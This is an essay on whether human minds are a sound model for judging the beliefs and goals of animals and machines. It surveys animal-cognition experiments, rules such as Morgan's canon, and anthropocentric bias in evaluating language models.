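Machines share no ancestors with us. A chess program may play like a person, but its programmers built it to find good moves, and it could find them in many ways that no human player uses. Sober says, with some hesitation, that we cannot extrapolate from ourselves to computers at all. However, two systems can be connected by things other than common descent. Pupils of one teacher tend to resemble each other, and if I have flu, my neighbour is more likely to have it too. A machine that had learned from people would have a connection with them that a thermostat lacks. To support the human model, that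 connection would have to reproduce people's inner states as well as their behaviour, and rewarding only the right behaviour does not guarantee this.

Even if the objection succeeds, it shows only that the human case is not evidence about systems such as machines and worms. We could still have other grounds for attributing beliefs to them. Sober distinguishes between reasoning from our own case and the ordinary scientific practice of explaining a system's behaviour by supposing that it is in a certain state. He would use the second method for creatures from another planet. Someone could similarly argue that a worm has goals because goals explain its behaviour better than anything else does.

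### Using the model without believing it

We can also answer the objection by claiming less when we extend the model. Godfrey-Smith (2005), in *Folk Psychology as a Model*, compares everyday talk of beliefs and desires to the models that biologists use to study evolution. Such a model is an imaginary system, simple enough to work through, that a scientist compares with a real one. To make a claim about the real system, the model's user must add a construal, Godfrey-Smith's term for a view about how the model resembles that system.

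People construe the same model differently on different occasions. A driver who wonders whether the man in the next lane wants to turn left needs only a prediction. A court deciding whether the same man feared for his life when he fired a gun needs to know what went on inside him. According to Godfrey-Smith, we can apply the model to a neighbour, his dog and even the part of society he belongs to, but we would naturally construe it differently each time.

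This weakens the objection, because we can check more than one kind of fit. We can find out whether "it wants food" correctly predicts where a worm will crawl without knowing what the worm's states are about. We can also keep parts of the model and drop others. Godfrey-Smith's example is the philosopher Kim Sterelny's work on the evolution of desire, which keeps only one part of the human model, the contrast between states that register how things are and states that register what the animal wants. A biologist could look for that contrast in a worm. If the same smell attracted hungry worms but not fed ones, there would be some reason to separate what the worm detects from what it needs.

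Godfrey-Smith also says that models are especially useful when the real system is complex and we know little about it. On that view, our ignorance of worms is a reason to use a model. But he is describing scientists who remain cautious about how closely the model resembles the real system. The objection applies again if someone adopts a stronger construal and claims that some state inside the worm is about food.

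He also accepts an unwelcome consequence of his account. If people often use the model without any definite construal, then many everyday remarks about beliefs are neither definitely true nor definitely false. He describes a 2003 conference where philosophers were discussing how rational a creature must be to have beliefs. Frank Jackson remarked that he thought it obvious that some animals have them. Godfrey-Smith says that much of the audience shifted to a looser way of using the model instead of disagreeing. This explanation is believable, but it makes agreement rather easy to reach. Finding out whether the dog really believes that the squirrel is in the oak requires knowing which construal is correct for dogs, and that takes evidence about dogs.

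### Hypotheses for experiments

Animal researchers often defend the human model even more modestly, as a source of hypotheses. Wynne quotes the psychologist Gordon Burghardt, who in 1991 recommended assuming, as a "heuristic method to formulate research agendas", that animals have private experiences. He considered the assumption useful if it led to results that anyone could verify. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* describes this as the usual method of cognitive ethology, the study of animals' minds through their behaviour.

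The objection does not defeat this use of the model, because nobody has to verify an idea before testing it. Allen compares research on intentionality with early research on gold. Chemists first sorted samples by colour, density and hardness, then revised their classification when they learned about atoms. If they had insisted on a precise definition at the start, they would have settled the very question they were trying to answer. Human beliefs could likewise give us a rough first classification, which we would then correct by comparing species.

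Wynne rejects even this use of the model, because he regards anthropomorphism as a pre-scientific notion. That seems too strict, since a hypothesis can come from anywhere as long as the test is fair. He would have a stronger case against a researcher who took any behaviour that fit the hypothesis as confirmation of it.

However, it can be difficult to devise a fair test. *Snipping or Editing?* explains what Povinelli and his colleague Jennifer Vonk call the logical problem. Suppose a chimpanzee leaves a banana alone while a dominant male is facing it. The chimpanzee may have worked out that he can see the banana, or it may have learned that dominant males tend to take food they are facing. Both explanations start from the same visible cues and end in the same behaviour, but the first adds a step in which the chimpanzee attributes a mental state to the male. Repeating the observation would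 not show researchers whether that step occurs.

Experiments can do better by using a cue whose meaning the animal knows only from its own experience. In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed letting chimpanzees wear two pairs of goggles with different coloured rims, one pair see-through and the other opaque, and then choose between people wearing them. A chimpanzee that had never seen how people behave in the goggles would have no rule about them to follow. If it begged only from people in the see-through pair, the best explanation would be that it had used its own experience to work out what they could see. A determined critic could still invent another rule, but an animal with no grasp of seeing would be much less likely to behave this way than to behave as it did with the banana. An experiment can therefore lower this probability, which research on people could not supply.

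Hypotheses that come only from the human case also have a weakness that experiments will not fix. Researchers who ask whether animals do what people do may never ask about things that people don't do. Lyon and Keijzer complain that cognitive scientists concentrated on human abilities and so largely rejected the work of early twentieth-century psychologists, who took the behaviour of amoebas seriously as evidence about cognition. The human model can therefore be a good source of hypotheses but is a bad one to rely on alone.

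### What survives of the human model

The objection defeats the human model as a general standard. To judge a worm's states by how closely they resemble ours, we would need to know what the worm's states are like, and we don't. We can still use humans as a starting point, because we can investigate an idea before we have any support for it. The human case is also some evidence about the mind of a close relative, such as a chimpanzee, if both species inherited a behaviour from the same ancestor and nobody knows of a relevant difference in their brains.

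The objection is about how we could find out whether a worm has a belief. It doesn't count against the claim that mental words apply first of all to human beings and to what behaves like them, because that claim is about what it would mean to say that a worm has a belief.

### Denying beliefs and goals

People who accept the objection sometimes conclude that worms and frogs have no beliefs or goals, but the human case may be just as poor a basis for that conclusion. In the cupboard example, 10 of the 100 hungry people with the belief would stay away, and so would 90 of the 100 without it. If a man stays away, our confidence that he has the belief should fall from 0.50 to 0.10. A hungry dog that stays away from a closed box of food may believe that the food is there but be unable to lift the lid, or be afraid of the box. If dogs with the belief would stay away 70% of the time, and dogs without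 it 90% of the time, our confidence should fall only to 0.44. Someone who used the human figures would be far too sure that the dog had no such belief.

Andrews and Huss, in *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, find a similar mistake in how some psychologists use statistics. An experimenter usually begins with a null hypothesis, such as that chimpanzees do not understand what others see, and asks whether the results are strong enough to reject it. Students learn that rejecting a true null hypothesis is worse than failing to reject a false one. That is reasonable if "failing to reject" means withholding judgement, which involves no false claim. But some researchers go on to assert that the animals lack the ability. Andrews and Huss quote a paper that Povinelli co-wrote, which says of a human ability to reinterpret the world that nonhuman animals "didn't (and still don't) get it". If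 this is wrong, Andrews and Huss see no reason to consider it a less serious error than wrongly crediting an animal with the ability.

They also argue that the statistical method doesn't require the null hypothesis to be the negative one. Some people would be amazed if chimpanzees could read minds, and others would be just as amazed if such close relatives of ours had none of our psychological abilities. Sober makes the same point about rules of caution such as Morgan's canon, which favours explanations that use "lower" mental faculties. Such a rule makes one kind of error rarer, but a rule that favoured anthropomorphism would make the opposite kind rarer, so reducing one kind of error isn't enough to justify either rule.

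This symmetry holds only as long as we know nothing else about the system. We can deny that a thermostat has beliefs without comparing it to a person, because we know its whole mechanism, and one trigger and one switch explain everything it does. A similar argument about a single reflex in a worm would show only that this reflex is no evidence of belief, and the worm might do other things that are. Romanes likewise took an animal's ability to learn as evidence that it had a mind, but refused to take a failure to learn as proof that it had none.

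The objection therefore counts equally against attributing beliefs to an animal because it resembles us and against denying them because it does not. It counts much less against a denial based on a known mechanism. Whether an animal has experiences is harder to judge. We don't know which mechanisms produce experience, so tracing the worm's mechanisms would not settle whether it feels anything. For now, the reasonable course is to leave that question open.

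## Errors from judging animals by human standards

Researchers and pet owners have credited animals with human mental states on poor evidence, and they have also missed animals' abilities because they looked for them in ways that suited people. Later experiments exposed some of these mistakes, so we can examine how each happened and whether any of the rules scientists have proposed would have prevented it.

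### Why people project

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that how readily we see a human mind in something else depends on our knowledge of people and on two motives, the wish to understand and predict what goes on around us and the wish for company. We learn about people early and know a great deal about them, so this knowledge comes to mind first when we meet something unfamiliar, particularly if it looks or moves like a person. Both motives make us rely more on that knowledge.

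In *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues tested whether the wish to predict things leads people to see minds in them. In a survey of students, the more often a student's computer broke down, the more it seemed to the student to have a mind of its own. Unreliable computers might differ from reliable ones in other ways, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 32 people to rate 30 robotic gadgets, including Clocky, a furry alarm clock. Some participants read that they could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. The others read that it would do one or the other, but that they could not choose which. Every gadget had a predictable and an unpredictable description, and each participant read the unpredictable one for half of the gadgets.

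Participants rated the unpredictable gadgets an average of 2.02 on a scale from 1 to 7 for traits such as having a mind, free will and emotions, compared with 1.69 for the predictable ones. They also found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so they were not rating them higher on everything. The difference is reliable but small, and both averages are near the bottom of the scale. Unpredictability made people slightly more inclined to see the gadgets as humanlike, but it did not persuade many of them that devices such as alarm clocks can think.

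The evidence that loneliness leads people to anthropomorphise is weaker. Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008), in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction*, reported that lonely people anthropomorphised more. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, repeated the survey part of that work with 885 Americans and found little or no sign of the link. They also found that people saw less of a mind in gadgets they thought they could control, which supports the view that people anthropomorphise things to predict what they will do. Chambers (2024), in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, calls the result a non-replication, although one reviewer worried that the participants had anthropomorphised very little to begin with. *Differential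 relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* surveyed 217 adults and found that lonelier people reported more anthropomorphism in their present lives, but people with more social ties reported more of it overall.

Evolution may have favoured our habit of attributing minds to other things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by the psychologist Justin Barrett. Someone who mistakes a bush moving in the wind for a predator loses little, whereas someone who mistakes a predator for a bush may die. If Barrett is right, we tend to err by seeing minds where there are none. The paper's main concern is that language models now trigger this habit by talking.

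The gadget results are a reason to distrust instinctive use of the human model. People more readily see a mind in things they cannot predict, and these are often things they understand poorly. The impression of a mind is therefore likely to be strong when they can do little to check it.

### Whether children start from humans

If the human model were innate, we would expect to find it in young children everywhere. In 1985, the psychologist Susan Carey seemed to have found it. She told some children in Boston that people have an omentum, a fold of tissue in the abdomen that the children had never heard of. She told others that dogs or bees have one. Some days later, she asked the children which other things have one. Four-year-olds who had learned the fact about people extended it to other animals, especially those most like people. Those who had learned it about dogs or bees hardly extended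 it at all, and children were more likely to reason from people to dogs than from dogs to people. Older children and adults treated people as one animal among others. Carey concluded that all young children understand animals by comparing them with people, and must replace this way of thinking before they can learn biology.

Other researchers did not find the pattern outside cities, but they had changed the procedure, and even city children sometimes failed to show the pattern under the new one. Medin, Waxman and colleagues (2010), in *Human-centeredness is Not a Universal Feature of Young Children's Reasoning*, therefore returned to a method close to Carey's. They interviewed 381 children aged four to ten in Chicago, in the small Wisconsin town of Shawano, and on the neighbouring reservation of the Menominee, a Native American people. They told each child either that people have an omentum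 or that dogs do. A day or two later, they showed the child 16 pictures, from a bear to a pencil, and asked which of the things had one.

The four- and five-year-olds in Chicago answered much as the children in Carey's study had. Rural European American children of that age in Shawano were more likely to extend the fact to other animals when they had learned it about a dog than when they had learned it about a person. The youngest Menominee children extended it more readily from a person, but they were no more willing to reason from people to dogs than from dogs to people. In the Menominee origin story, humans came from the bear. Of the youngest Menominee children who had learned that people have an omentum, 86% said that bears have one too, compared with 67% in Chicago and 52% in Shawano.

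Each group of the youngest children had only 20 to 28 members, and some differences between communities were too small to be reliable. The most reliable result is that city children were less willing than rural European American children to generalise from a dog. One explanation is that they know less about dogs. Medin and colleagues mention a Japanese study in which Tokyo children who looked after goldfish generalised to similar animals from goldfish as well as from people. On this view, children reason from whatever they know best, which in a city is usually people. But the researchers found no reliable difference between children with and without pets, so familiarity may be only part of the explanation.

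Rural children might also begin with the human-centred pattern but lose it sooner. To find out, Herrmann, Waxman and Medin (2010, *Anthropocentrism is not the first step in children's reasoning*) devised a version of the task that three-year-olds could manage. Two puppets disagree about whether an animal has the new organ, and the child points to the one they think is right. City five-year-olds generalised more from people, as before. City three-year-olds showed no such preference and generalised from dogs as well as from people, so city children seem to pick up the pattern between three and five.

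Children may learn to judge animals by human standards partly from books and films. Waxman, Herrmann and colleagues (2014), in *Humans (really) are animals*, told some of 62 five-year-olds from the Chicago area that people have "andro" inside them, and told the others that dogs do. They then read to each child for three minutes, either from a story about the Berenstain Bears, who wear clothes and hold birthday parties, or from an animal encyclopedia. Among the children told about dogs, 94% of those who heard the encyclopedia said that bears have andro, against 69% of those who heard the story. Three minutes can hardly have taught the children a new way of thinking about animals, so they must already have been able to think about them in both ways. *Do cavies talk?* reports that preschoolers are also more likely to credit an animal with human traits after hearing a book that humanises it.

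These studies count against the claim that children everywhere begin by understanding animals as versions of people. They are weaker evidence about how children attribute beliefs and desires, because the children were reasoning about hidden organs. A three-year-old who infers what is inside a bear as readily from a dog as from herself may still explain the dog's behaviour the way she explains her brother's. The studies do show that one habit psychologists had taken for a fixed starting point depends on where a child grows up, and that a different book can suspend it.

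### The guilty look of dogs

Many dog owners say they can tell when their dog has done something wrong. The dog lowers its ears, tucks in its tail and avoids their eyes, and some owners say it does this before they find the chewed shoe. They take the look to show guilt, which would require the dog to judge its own action against a rule.

The psychologist Alexandra Horowitz tested this by separating the misdeed from the owner's reaction. In *Disambiguating the "guilty look"* (Horowitz, 2009), the owners of 14 dogs told their dogs not to eat a treat and left the room. While an owner was away, either the dog ate the treat or the experimenter took it. The owner then came back and was told, sometimes falsely, whether the dog had obeyed. Owners scolded dogs that had supposedly eaten the treat and greeted the others warmly, so some dogs were scolded even though they had obeyed, and some that had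 eaten the treat were greeted warmly.

Horowitz used video to count the elements of the guilty look that each dog showed. Dogs that had eaten the treat showed no more of them than dogs that had not, but dogs whose owners scolded them showed more than dogs whose owners greeted them. Scolding had the greatest effect on dogs that had not eaten the treat. Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015), in *Are owners' reports of their dogs' 'guilty look' influenced*, suggest that the scolding may have frightened these dogs more because, unlike the dogs that had eaten the treat, they did not expect it.

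Scolding might hide whatever the dog does beforehand, so Ostojić and colleagues tested 96 dogs in Croatia without it. They again used forbidden food, which either the dog ate or the experimenter took away. In half of the cases in each group, the experimenter then put a piece of food back where the owner had left it, in case the sight of an empty spot made dogs look guilty. The returning owners watched their dogs for ten seconds, without speaking to them or touching them, and said whether they thought the dog had eaten the food. They said yes for 26 of the 48 dogs that had eaten it and for 26 of the 48 that had not.

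For the hungry man at the cupboard, the question was how often people without the belief would do the same thing. The researchers measured the equivalent figure for dogs and found that innocent dogs showed the guilty look as often as guilty ones. An owner who starts with a 50% suspicion should therefore still have a 50% suspicion after looking at the dog. The owners' mistake was to assume that a look that goes with guilt in people would be rare in innocent dogs.

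The experiments have limits. While the owner was out, a stranger stayed with each dog and tapped the floor near the food if the dog hesitated, which the dog could have taken as permission. The results also show only that this look is no sign of guilt, not that dogs never feel it. Horowitz describes the look as a response to the owner's behaviour, and Ostojić and colleagues read it as fear. Fear is a human word too, so they are still using people as the model, but it fits the evidence better than guilt does.

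### Elephants and sticks

Elephants have large brains, and they use branches to swat flies and scratch themselves. Yet for a long time they did badly on tests of whether they could suddenly see how to reach food with a tool, as some chimpanzees can. The usual test supplied sticks, which an ape can use to rake in a banana. An elephant could in principle do the same by holding the stick in its trunk.

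In a study published in 2011, Preston Foerder and colleagues hung fruit out of reach of three Asian elephants at the National Zoo in Washington and left sticks lying around. None used a stick to get the fruit. The researchers then gave them a large plastic cube. In the seventh session with it, a seven-year-old male called Kandula pushed the cube under the fruit, stepped onto it with his front feet and reached the food, without first trying out the movements. Later he fetched the cube from other parts of the yard. When the researchers took it away, he stood on other objects, and when they gave him only small ones, he tried to stack them.

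Foerder and colleagues argued that the stick test had been unfair because elephants use their trunks to find food as well as to hold things. A person holding a stick can still see the banana, but an elephant finds food largely by smell and touch, with the tip of its trunk, and it can't use the tip this way while its trunk is wrapped round a stick. The psychologist Benjamin Beck had found a similar problem with gibbons in the 1960s. They failed to pull in food with strings that lay flat on the ground, because their long, hooked fingers are bad at picking things up from a surface, but they succeeded when Beck raised the strings.

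Only one of the three elephants solved the problem, and he had played with such objects before, so his success doesn't show how common the ability is among elephants. But researchers had taken failure with sticks as evidence that elephants lack a certain kind of insight, and one clear success is enough to show that an elephant can have that insight and still fail with sticks.

### What chimpanzees know about seeing

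In the 1990s Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let young chimpanzees beg for food from one of two people, only one of whom could see them. The chimpanzees chose correctly when one person faced them and the other faced away. But they begged just as often from a person with a bucket over her head as from one holding a bucket beside it, and just as often from a person with a blindfold over her eyes as from one with a blindfold over her mouth. A human child of about three would find this easy. Povinelli and Eddy concluded that chimpanzees may not understand seeing.

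Brian Hare and colleagues suspected that chimpanzees had done poorly in earlier tests because of the test situation, not because they lacked the ability being tested. Wild chimpanzees rarely have anyone offering them food, but they often have rivals who will take it. In 2000 the researchers put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room with two pieces of food in it. The subordinate could see both pieces, but a barrier hid one from the dominant. The subordinates went mostly for the hidden piece, even when the researchers let them set off first so that the dominant's movements couldn't guide them. When the barrier was transparent, the preference disappeared.

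Two years later Povinelli and a colleague repeated the experiment and did not get the same result. In 2007 Juliane Bräuer and colleagues gave the animals more space and got the original result again. They suggested that competition in the smaller space had been too fierce for the subordinates to choose. Povinelli and Vonk's logical problem still remains, because a subordinate could be following a learned rule about dominants' faces.

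Heyes's proposal about goggles was meant to deal with this, and in 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues published a version that used barriers. Some great apes learned from experience that a barrier was opaque, while others learned that a barrier that looked the same from a distance was see-through up close. They all then watched films in which a man stood behind such a barrier while someone else moved an object he wanted. The apes that had experienced the opaque barrier tended to look towards the place where the man had last seen the object, as if they expected him to search there, but the other apes did not. Since both groups watched the same films, a rule about faces and lines of sight would not explain the difference.

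The human standard misled researchers less obviously here than with the elephants, because nothing about a chimpanzee's body stops it from choosing between two people. The begging test relied on an assumption from human life, that others will share food with you if they notice you, which a human child has every reason to make. According to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *More Than One Cognition*, Bräuer and Natalie Uomini found a related assumption when they reviewed 40 years of research. Psychologists expect an animal's mental skills to occur together because they do in people, so a failure at one task makes them doubt the rest. But chimpanzees, dogs and New Caledonian crows are each highly skilled in one area and poor in others that supposedly go with it.

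### The mirror test

Researchers have since mostly agreed about the elephants and the sticks, but they still disagree about mirrors. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup gave four chimpanzees a mirror for ten days. At first they threatened it as they would a stranger, but later they used it to inspect their teeth and other parts they couldn't normally see. He then anaesthetised them and dabbed an odourless red dye above one eye and on one ear. When they woke, they took little notice of the marks until he brought back the mirror, and then they touched the marks repeatedly. Monkeys given the same treatment did not. Gallup concluded that chimpanzees have a concept of themselves and that monkeys probably lack one.

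The mirror test for self-recognition suits an animal that relies on sight, has hands and cares about a spot on its face. Two elephants failed it in the 1980s with a mirror much smaller than they were. In 2006, one of three elephants at the Bronx Zoo passed with a mirror about two and a half metres square. Dogs fail, but they recognise one another mainly by smell. Horowitz found in 2017 that dogs sniff their own urine for longer when someone has added another scent to it, although a dog could find the altered smell interesting without recognising the original as its own.

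Children in Western countries usually pass the mirror test by the age of two. But when Tanya Broesch and colleagues tested 82 children in rural Kenya, some as old as six, only two touched or removed the mark. Most stood still and stared. The researchers thought it more likely that the children recognised their reflections but were unsure what they were allowed to do about the mark than that they had no concept of themselves. We make that allowance for children because we have plenty of other evidence about them, but we seldom have as much about monkeys.

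The cleaner wrasse, a finger-length reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, is the most surprising candidate for mirror self-recognition. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that wrasse first attacked their reflections, then behaved oddly in front of the mirror, for instance swimming upside down, and then settled into looking at it. The researchers injected a small brown mark under the skin of the throat, where a fish can see it only in a mirror. Three of four fish scraped their throats against the bottom of the tank after looking in the mirror. They did not scrape when the mark was colourless, or when it was brown but there was no mirror.

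Critics, including Gallup, replied that a brown spot looks like a parasite. Cleaner wrasse find food by looking for such spots, so a wrasse that mistook its reflection for another fish might scrape itself after seeing one, without recognizing itself. The injection might also itch, but an itch alone would explain the results only if it bothered the fish just when they had a mirror and a visible mark. The parasite objection is more serious. In 2022 Kohda's team reported that all 14 fish in a new group scraped at brown marks, and that fish with blue or green marks never did.

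Critics take that last result as confirmation that the fish were reacting to a parasite and not to a change in themselves, while Kohda's team takes it to show that an animal will respond only to a mark it has reason to care about. A blue dot may matter as little to a wrasse as mud on the leg does to a farm animal. In 2023 the team reported that wrasse familiar with mirrors attack photographs of strangers but not of themselves, which is hard to explain if they take their own image for another fish. They may still have learned only that this particular face is harmless.

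There is now fairly good evidence that the fish connect the image in the mirror with their own bodies, but more tests on fish will not settle whether this amounts to self-awareness. Most researchers accepted that chimpanzees were self-aware when they passed the mirror test, but many decided that the test must measure something less when a fish passed it. De Waal suggested that self-awareness comes in degrees and that the fish may have a modest amount. Kohda and colleagues had themselves asked whether the result should change our view of fish or our view of the test. It would be reasonable to trust the test less, but that would also weaken the evidence that chimpanzees are self-aware. Someone who accepts the same behaviour as proof of self-awareness in an ape but not in a fish is judging by how much the animal resembles us, not by the test result.

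### Rules against both errors

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed the best-known rule against such errors in 1894. Under Morgan's canon, we must not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if we can explain it by one that "stands lower in the psychological scale". Morgan accepted that we can interpret animals only through what we know of our own minds, and he meant the canon to limit how far we do so. His fox terrier Tony could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head, and a visitor would have said that Tony understood latches. But Morgan had watched Tony learn by trial and error. Tony used to push his head between the railings at various places, happened to lift the latch one day, and took weeks to do it smoothly.

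Morgan's canon gives the right answer about the guilty look, assuming that fear is lower than guilt. It would have led researchers to the wrong answer about the elephants, whose failure with sticks could be explained without crediting them with any insight. The most serious problem is deciding what "lower" means. If lower faculties are those that more species have, we can't apply the canon until we know which animals have which faculties, and that is what we are trying to find out. If they are the simpler ones, it is often unclear which explanation is simpler. A chimpanzee that had learned a separate rule for every posture of every rival might need more mental machinery than one that had grasped that rivals can see. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with the principle that we should accept no explanation, high or low, that goes beyond the evidence. This seems right,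 and it describes what Morgan did with Tony. He rejected understanding because he had seen the dog fumble, and he didn't need to rank faculties as higher or lower to do so.

De Waal, who complains of anthropodenial, would have us presume, until somebody shows otherwise, that close relatives that behave alike have similar mental processes. This presumption would have made psychologists slower to write off the begging chimpanzees, and common ancestry lends it some support for apes, as Sober's argument allows. But we can't use it to tell when a denial is mistaken. Accusing someone of anthropodenial implies that the animal has the trait in question, so the accusation is only as good as the evidence for that trait. A dog owner could have accused Horowitz of anthropodenial before she ran her experiment, and would have been wrong. The term also covers only the denial of traits that animals share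 with us, so it leaves out other oversights, such as a psychologist never wondering what an elephant learns through its trunk.

Burghardt introduced the term "critical anthropomorphism" in the mid-1980s for a method of making testable predictions about animals. Researchers imagine themselves in an animal's place, using everything known about its senses, way of life and evolutionary history. One of Burghardt's subjects was the hognose snake, which rolls over and plays dead when threatened. A person pretending to be dead would want to know whether the danger had gone, so Burghardt and Harry Greene tested newly hatched snakes. They found that the snakes took longer to recover when a person stood and stared at them than when the person looked away. We can learn something from this about what the snakes detect without believing that they are pretending in the human sense.

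The same method would have helped with the elephants, because anyone who imagined using their nose as a hand would have seen the problem with the sticks. Wynne rejects this method too, but a stronger objection than his is that it includes no procedure for being "critical". Two researchers who know the same facts about snakes can imagine different things, and Burghardt offers no way to choose between them except running the experiment, which any researcher would do anyway. Imagination also fails when the animal has senses that humans lack. The method is still the most useful of these proposals for designing tests, because it prompts researchers to find out how the animal lives before they decide what its failure means.

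The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in a 2013 article that psychologists often measure animals against an inflated picture of people, an error he calls "anthropofabulation". They assume that people work out what others see by abstract reasoning, then discount a chimpanzee's success because it might have relied on cues such as the direction of a face. But people also rely on such cues, and they are poor judges of how their own minds work, like the shoppers who chose stockings by position and denied it. Buckner recommends finding out how people actually do a task, under similar conditions, before asking whether an animal does it the same way.

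The best objection to Buckner's rule is that it could set the standard for understanding too low. If people and an animal both pass a test of understanding by using the same simple shortcut, we could conclude either that the animal understands as much as people do or that the test doesn't measure understanding in either of them. The rule makes the comparison fair but doesn't determine which conclusion is right. People can show that they understand in other ways, such as explaining themselves or handling a new case, and an animal would need to show something comparable.

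Horowitz and her successors studied the guilty look in dogs but did not put people through the same procedure. A child scolded for something she hasn't done may well hang her head and avoid her mother's eyes, so the look could turn out to be poor evidence of guilt in children too. We would still believe that children feel guilt, because they also confess to things nobody has noticed and try to put them right. Behaviour of that kind would be better evidence of guilt in dogs than their faces are.

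## Language models as a test of the human model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can admit to a mistake that nobody has noticed and try to fix it. We would take this as evidence that a child felt guilty, but it is much weaker evidence of guilt in a language model, because the model learned from human writing, which contains many confessions and apologies.

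Developers build such a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how a passage of text continues, using a huge collection of books, articles, computer code and online conversations. In post-training, the developers adjust it to make its answers more helpful, more accurate and less harmful. The resulting model does some things far better than humans do and others far worse, so it isn't a simpler version of a human being. Sober's argument from shared descent doesn't apply to the model, but the model is connected to people through the writing it learned from.

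### Whether humans are still the most complex case

Humans could once think about a wider range of things than any other known system, which made them the most complex systems known to have beliefs and goals. A language model can now write competently about more subjects, in more languages, than any one person can. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, add that AI systems outperform even experts at chess and at multiplying large numbers. People are still much better at walking over uneven ground and recognising objects in blurred photographs. Schwitzgebel and Pober don't think any one task should decide the matter, because sceptics about AI have repeatedly chosen a new task once machines mastered the old one.

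Whether language models have beliefs and goals is in dispute. If they do, the premise that humans are the most complex case may now be false. If they don't, the premise is still true, but a system can then be extremely capable without having any beliefs, so complexity is a poor guide to which systems have them. Either way, complexity is no longer a good reason to choose humans as the model. Certainty is still a good reason, because humans remain the case that nearly everyone accepts.

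Dennett had a different reason for trusting interpretations of complex systems. He thought that such systems' many interactions with the world rule out most of the alternatives. A model that handles only text may have few such interactions, however complex it is. Freire and colleagues recount a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a very intelligent octopus eavesdrops on messages between two stranded people. It learns to predict their replies well enough to impersonate one of them, but it fails when a good reply depends on circumstances it cannot observe.

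However, a system can learn a good deal about a world it never observes. Freire and colleagues also describe a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal record of the board position, and its behaviour changed when researchers altered that record. Many current models also process images and use software tools, so they have more connections with the world than the octopus had. Researchers can inspect and alter a language model's internals much more freely than a living brain, so the content of its states may be easier to investigate than that of a frog's.

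### Failures that do not show inability

Researchers who compare a language model with people can credit it with abilities it lacks or deny abilities it has. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) focus on the second mistake. They distinguish performance, how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, from competence, its computational capacity to meet that standard under fair conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or may perform badly despite competence because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers readily take a language model's failure as proof of incompetence but are wary of taking its success as proof of competence.

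They call one form of this bias "auxiliary oversight". It means overlooking the possibility that a model failed for some reason other than lacking the ability being tested, as the elephants did when holding a stick kept them from using the tips of their trunks. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can cause such failures.

- **Extra demands in the task.** Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence. They also measured directly which sentence each model considered more probable. The direct measure often gave better results, because a model can be sensitive to grammar without being good at answering questions about it.
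- **Too little computation.** A person may fail to solve a problem mentally but succeed with pen and paper, and models often do better if they can write out intermediate steps. Millière and Rathkopf tried an experimental model that can repeat an internal processing step before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" as the missing word, but after more it favoured "glow sticks".
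- **Interference inside the model.** Researchers trained a small network to add numbers that wrap round, like hours on a clock. It developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept spoiling its results until further training removed them.

A defender of language models could use such obstacles to excuse any failure. In one type of puzzle, ABC changes to ABE, and the solver must change MNO in the same way. Models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles, but did worse when Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool. Their reply holds up if a model can solve the shuffled puzzles once it has a tool for counting. If it still fails,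 Lewis and Mitchell are probably right.

### Nested sentences

Millière and Rathkopf's clearest example of an unfair comparison concerns sentences with one clause inside another. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested whether seven language models, including five versions of GPT-2, matched verbs to their subjects. According to Lappin's *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), the models were nearly perfect on sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are for his car". When the researchers added "near the cabinet" after "the man", the models did worse than chance. People generally do better than the models on these longer sentences, so the models seemed to lack a human grasp of sentence structure.

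Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people in such experiments had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. In a 2024 paper, he gave two versions of the Chinchilla model two example sentences before testing them. The smaller version then did at least as well as people, and the larger one did better than people on almost all the structures, including some with deeper nesting than anyone had tested on humans. Both versions were larger than the GPT-2 models, so comparing their results with the earlier ones does not show how much the examples helped. But both improved substantially when Lampinen gave them eight examples instead of two, so the examples did help.

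Later models have done far better than people on some of these sentences. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) used sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat" and asked whom the student liked. People answered such questions correctly 32.3% of the time, and GPT-5 98% of the time. This comparison may be unfair to the people. They saw the words one at a time, for less than half a second each, so they could not look back at the sentence as a reader normally would, and they had only five seconds to answer.

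GPT-5 did much worse on other sentences. "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" can lead readers to think that the man hunted the deer. On this and three similar types of sentence, GPT-5 averaged 46.8% with little time to reason, compared with 25.8% for people. When Amouyal and colleagues let it reason for longer, its score rose by 29 to 55 percentage points, depending on the type. They suggest that understanding nested sentences mainly requires working memory, which models have more of than people do, while understanding the misleading ones requires discarding a first interpretation.

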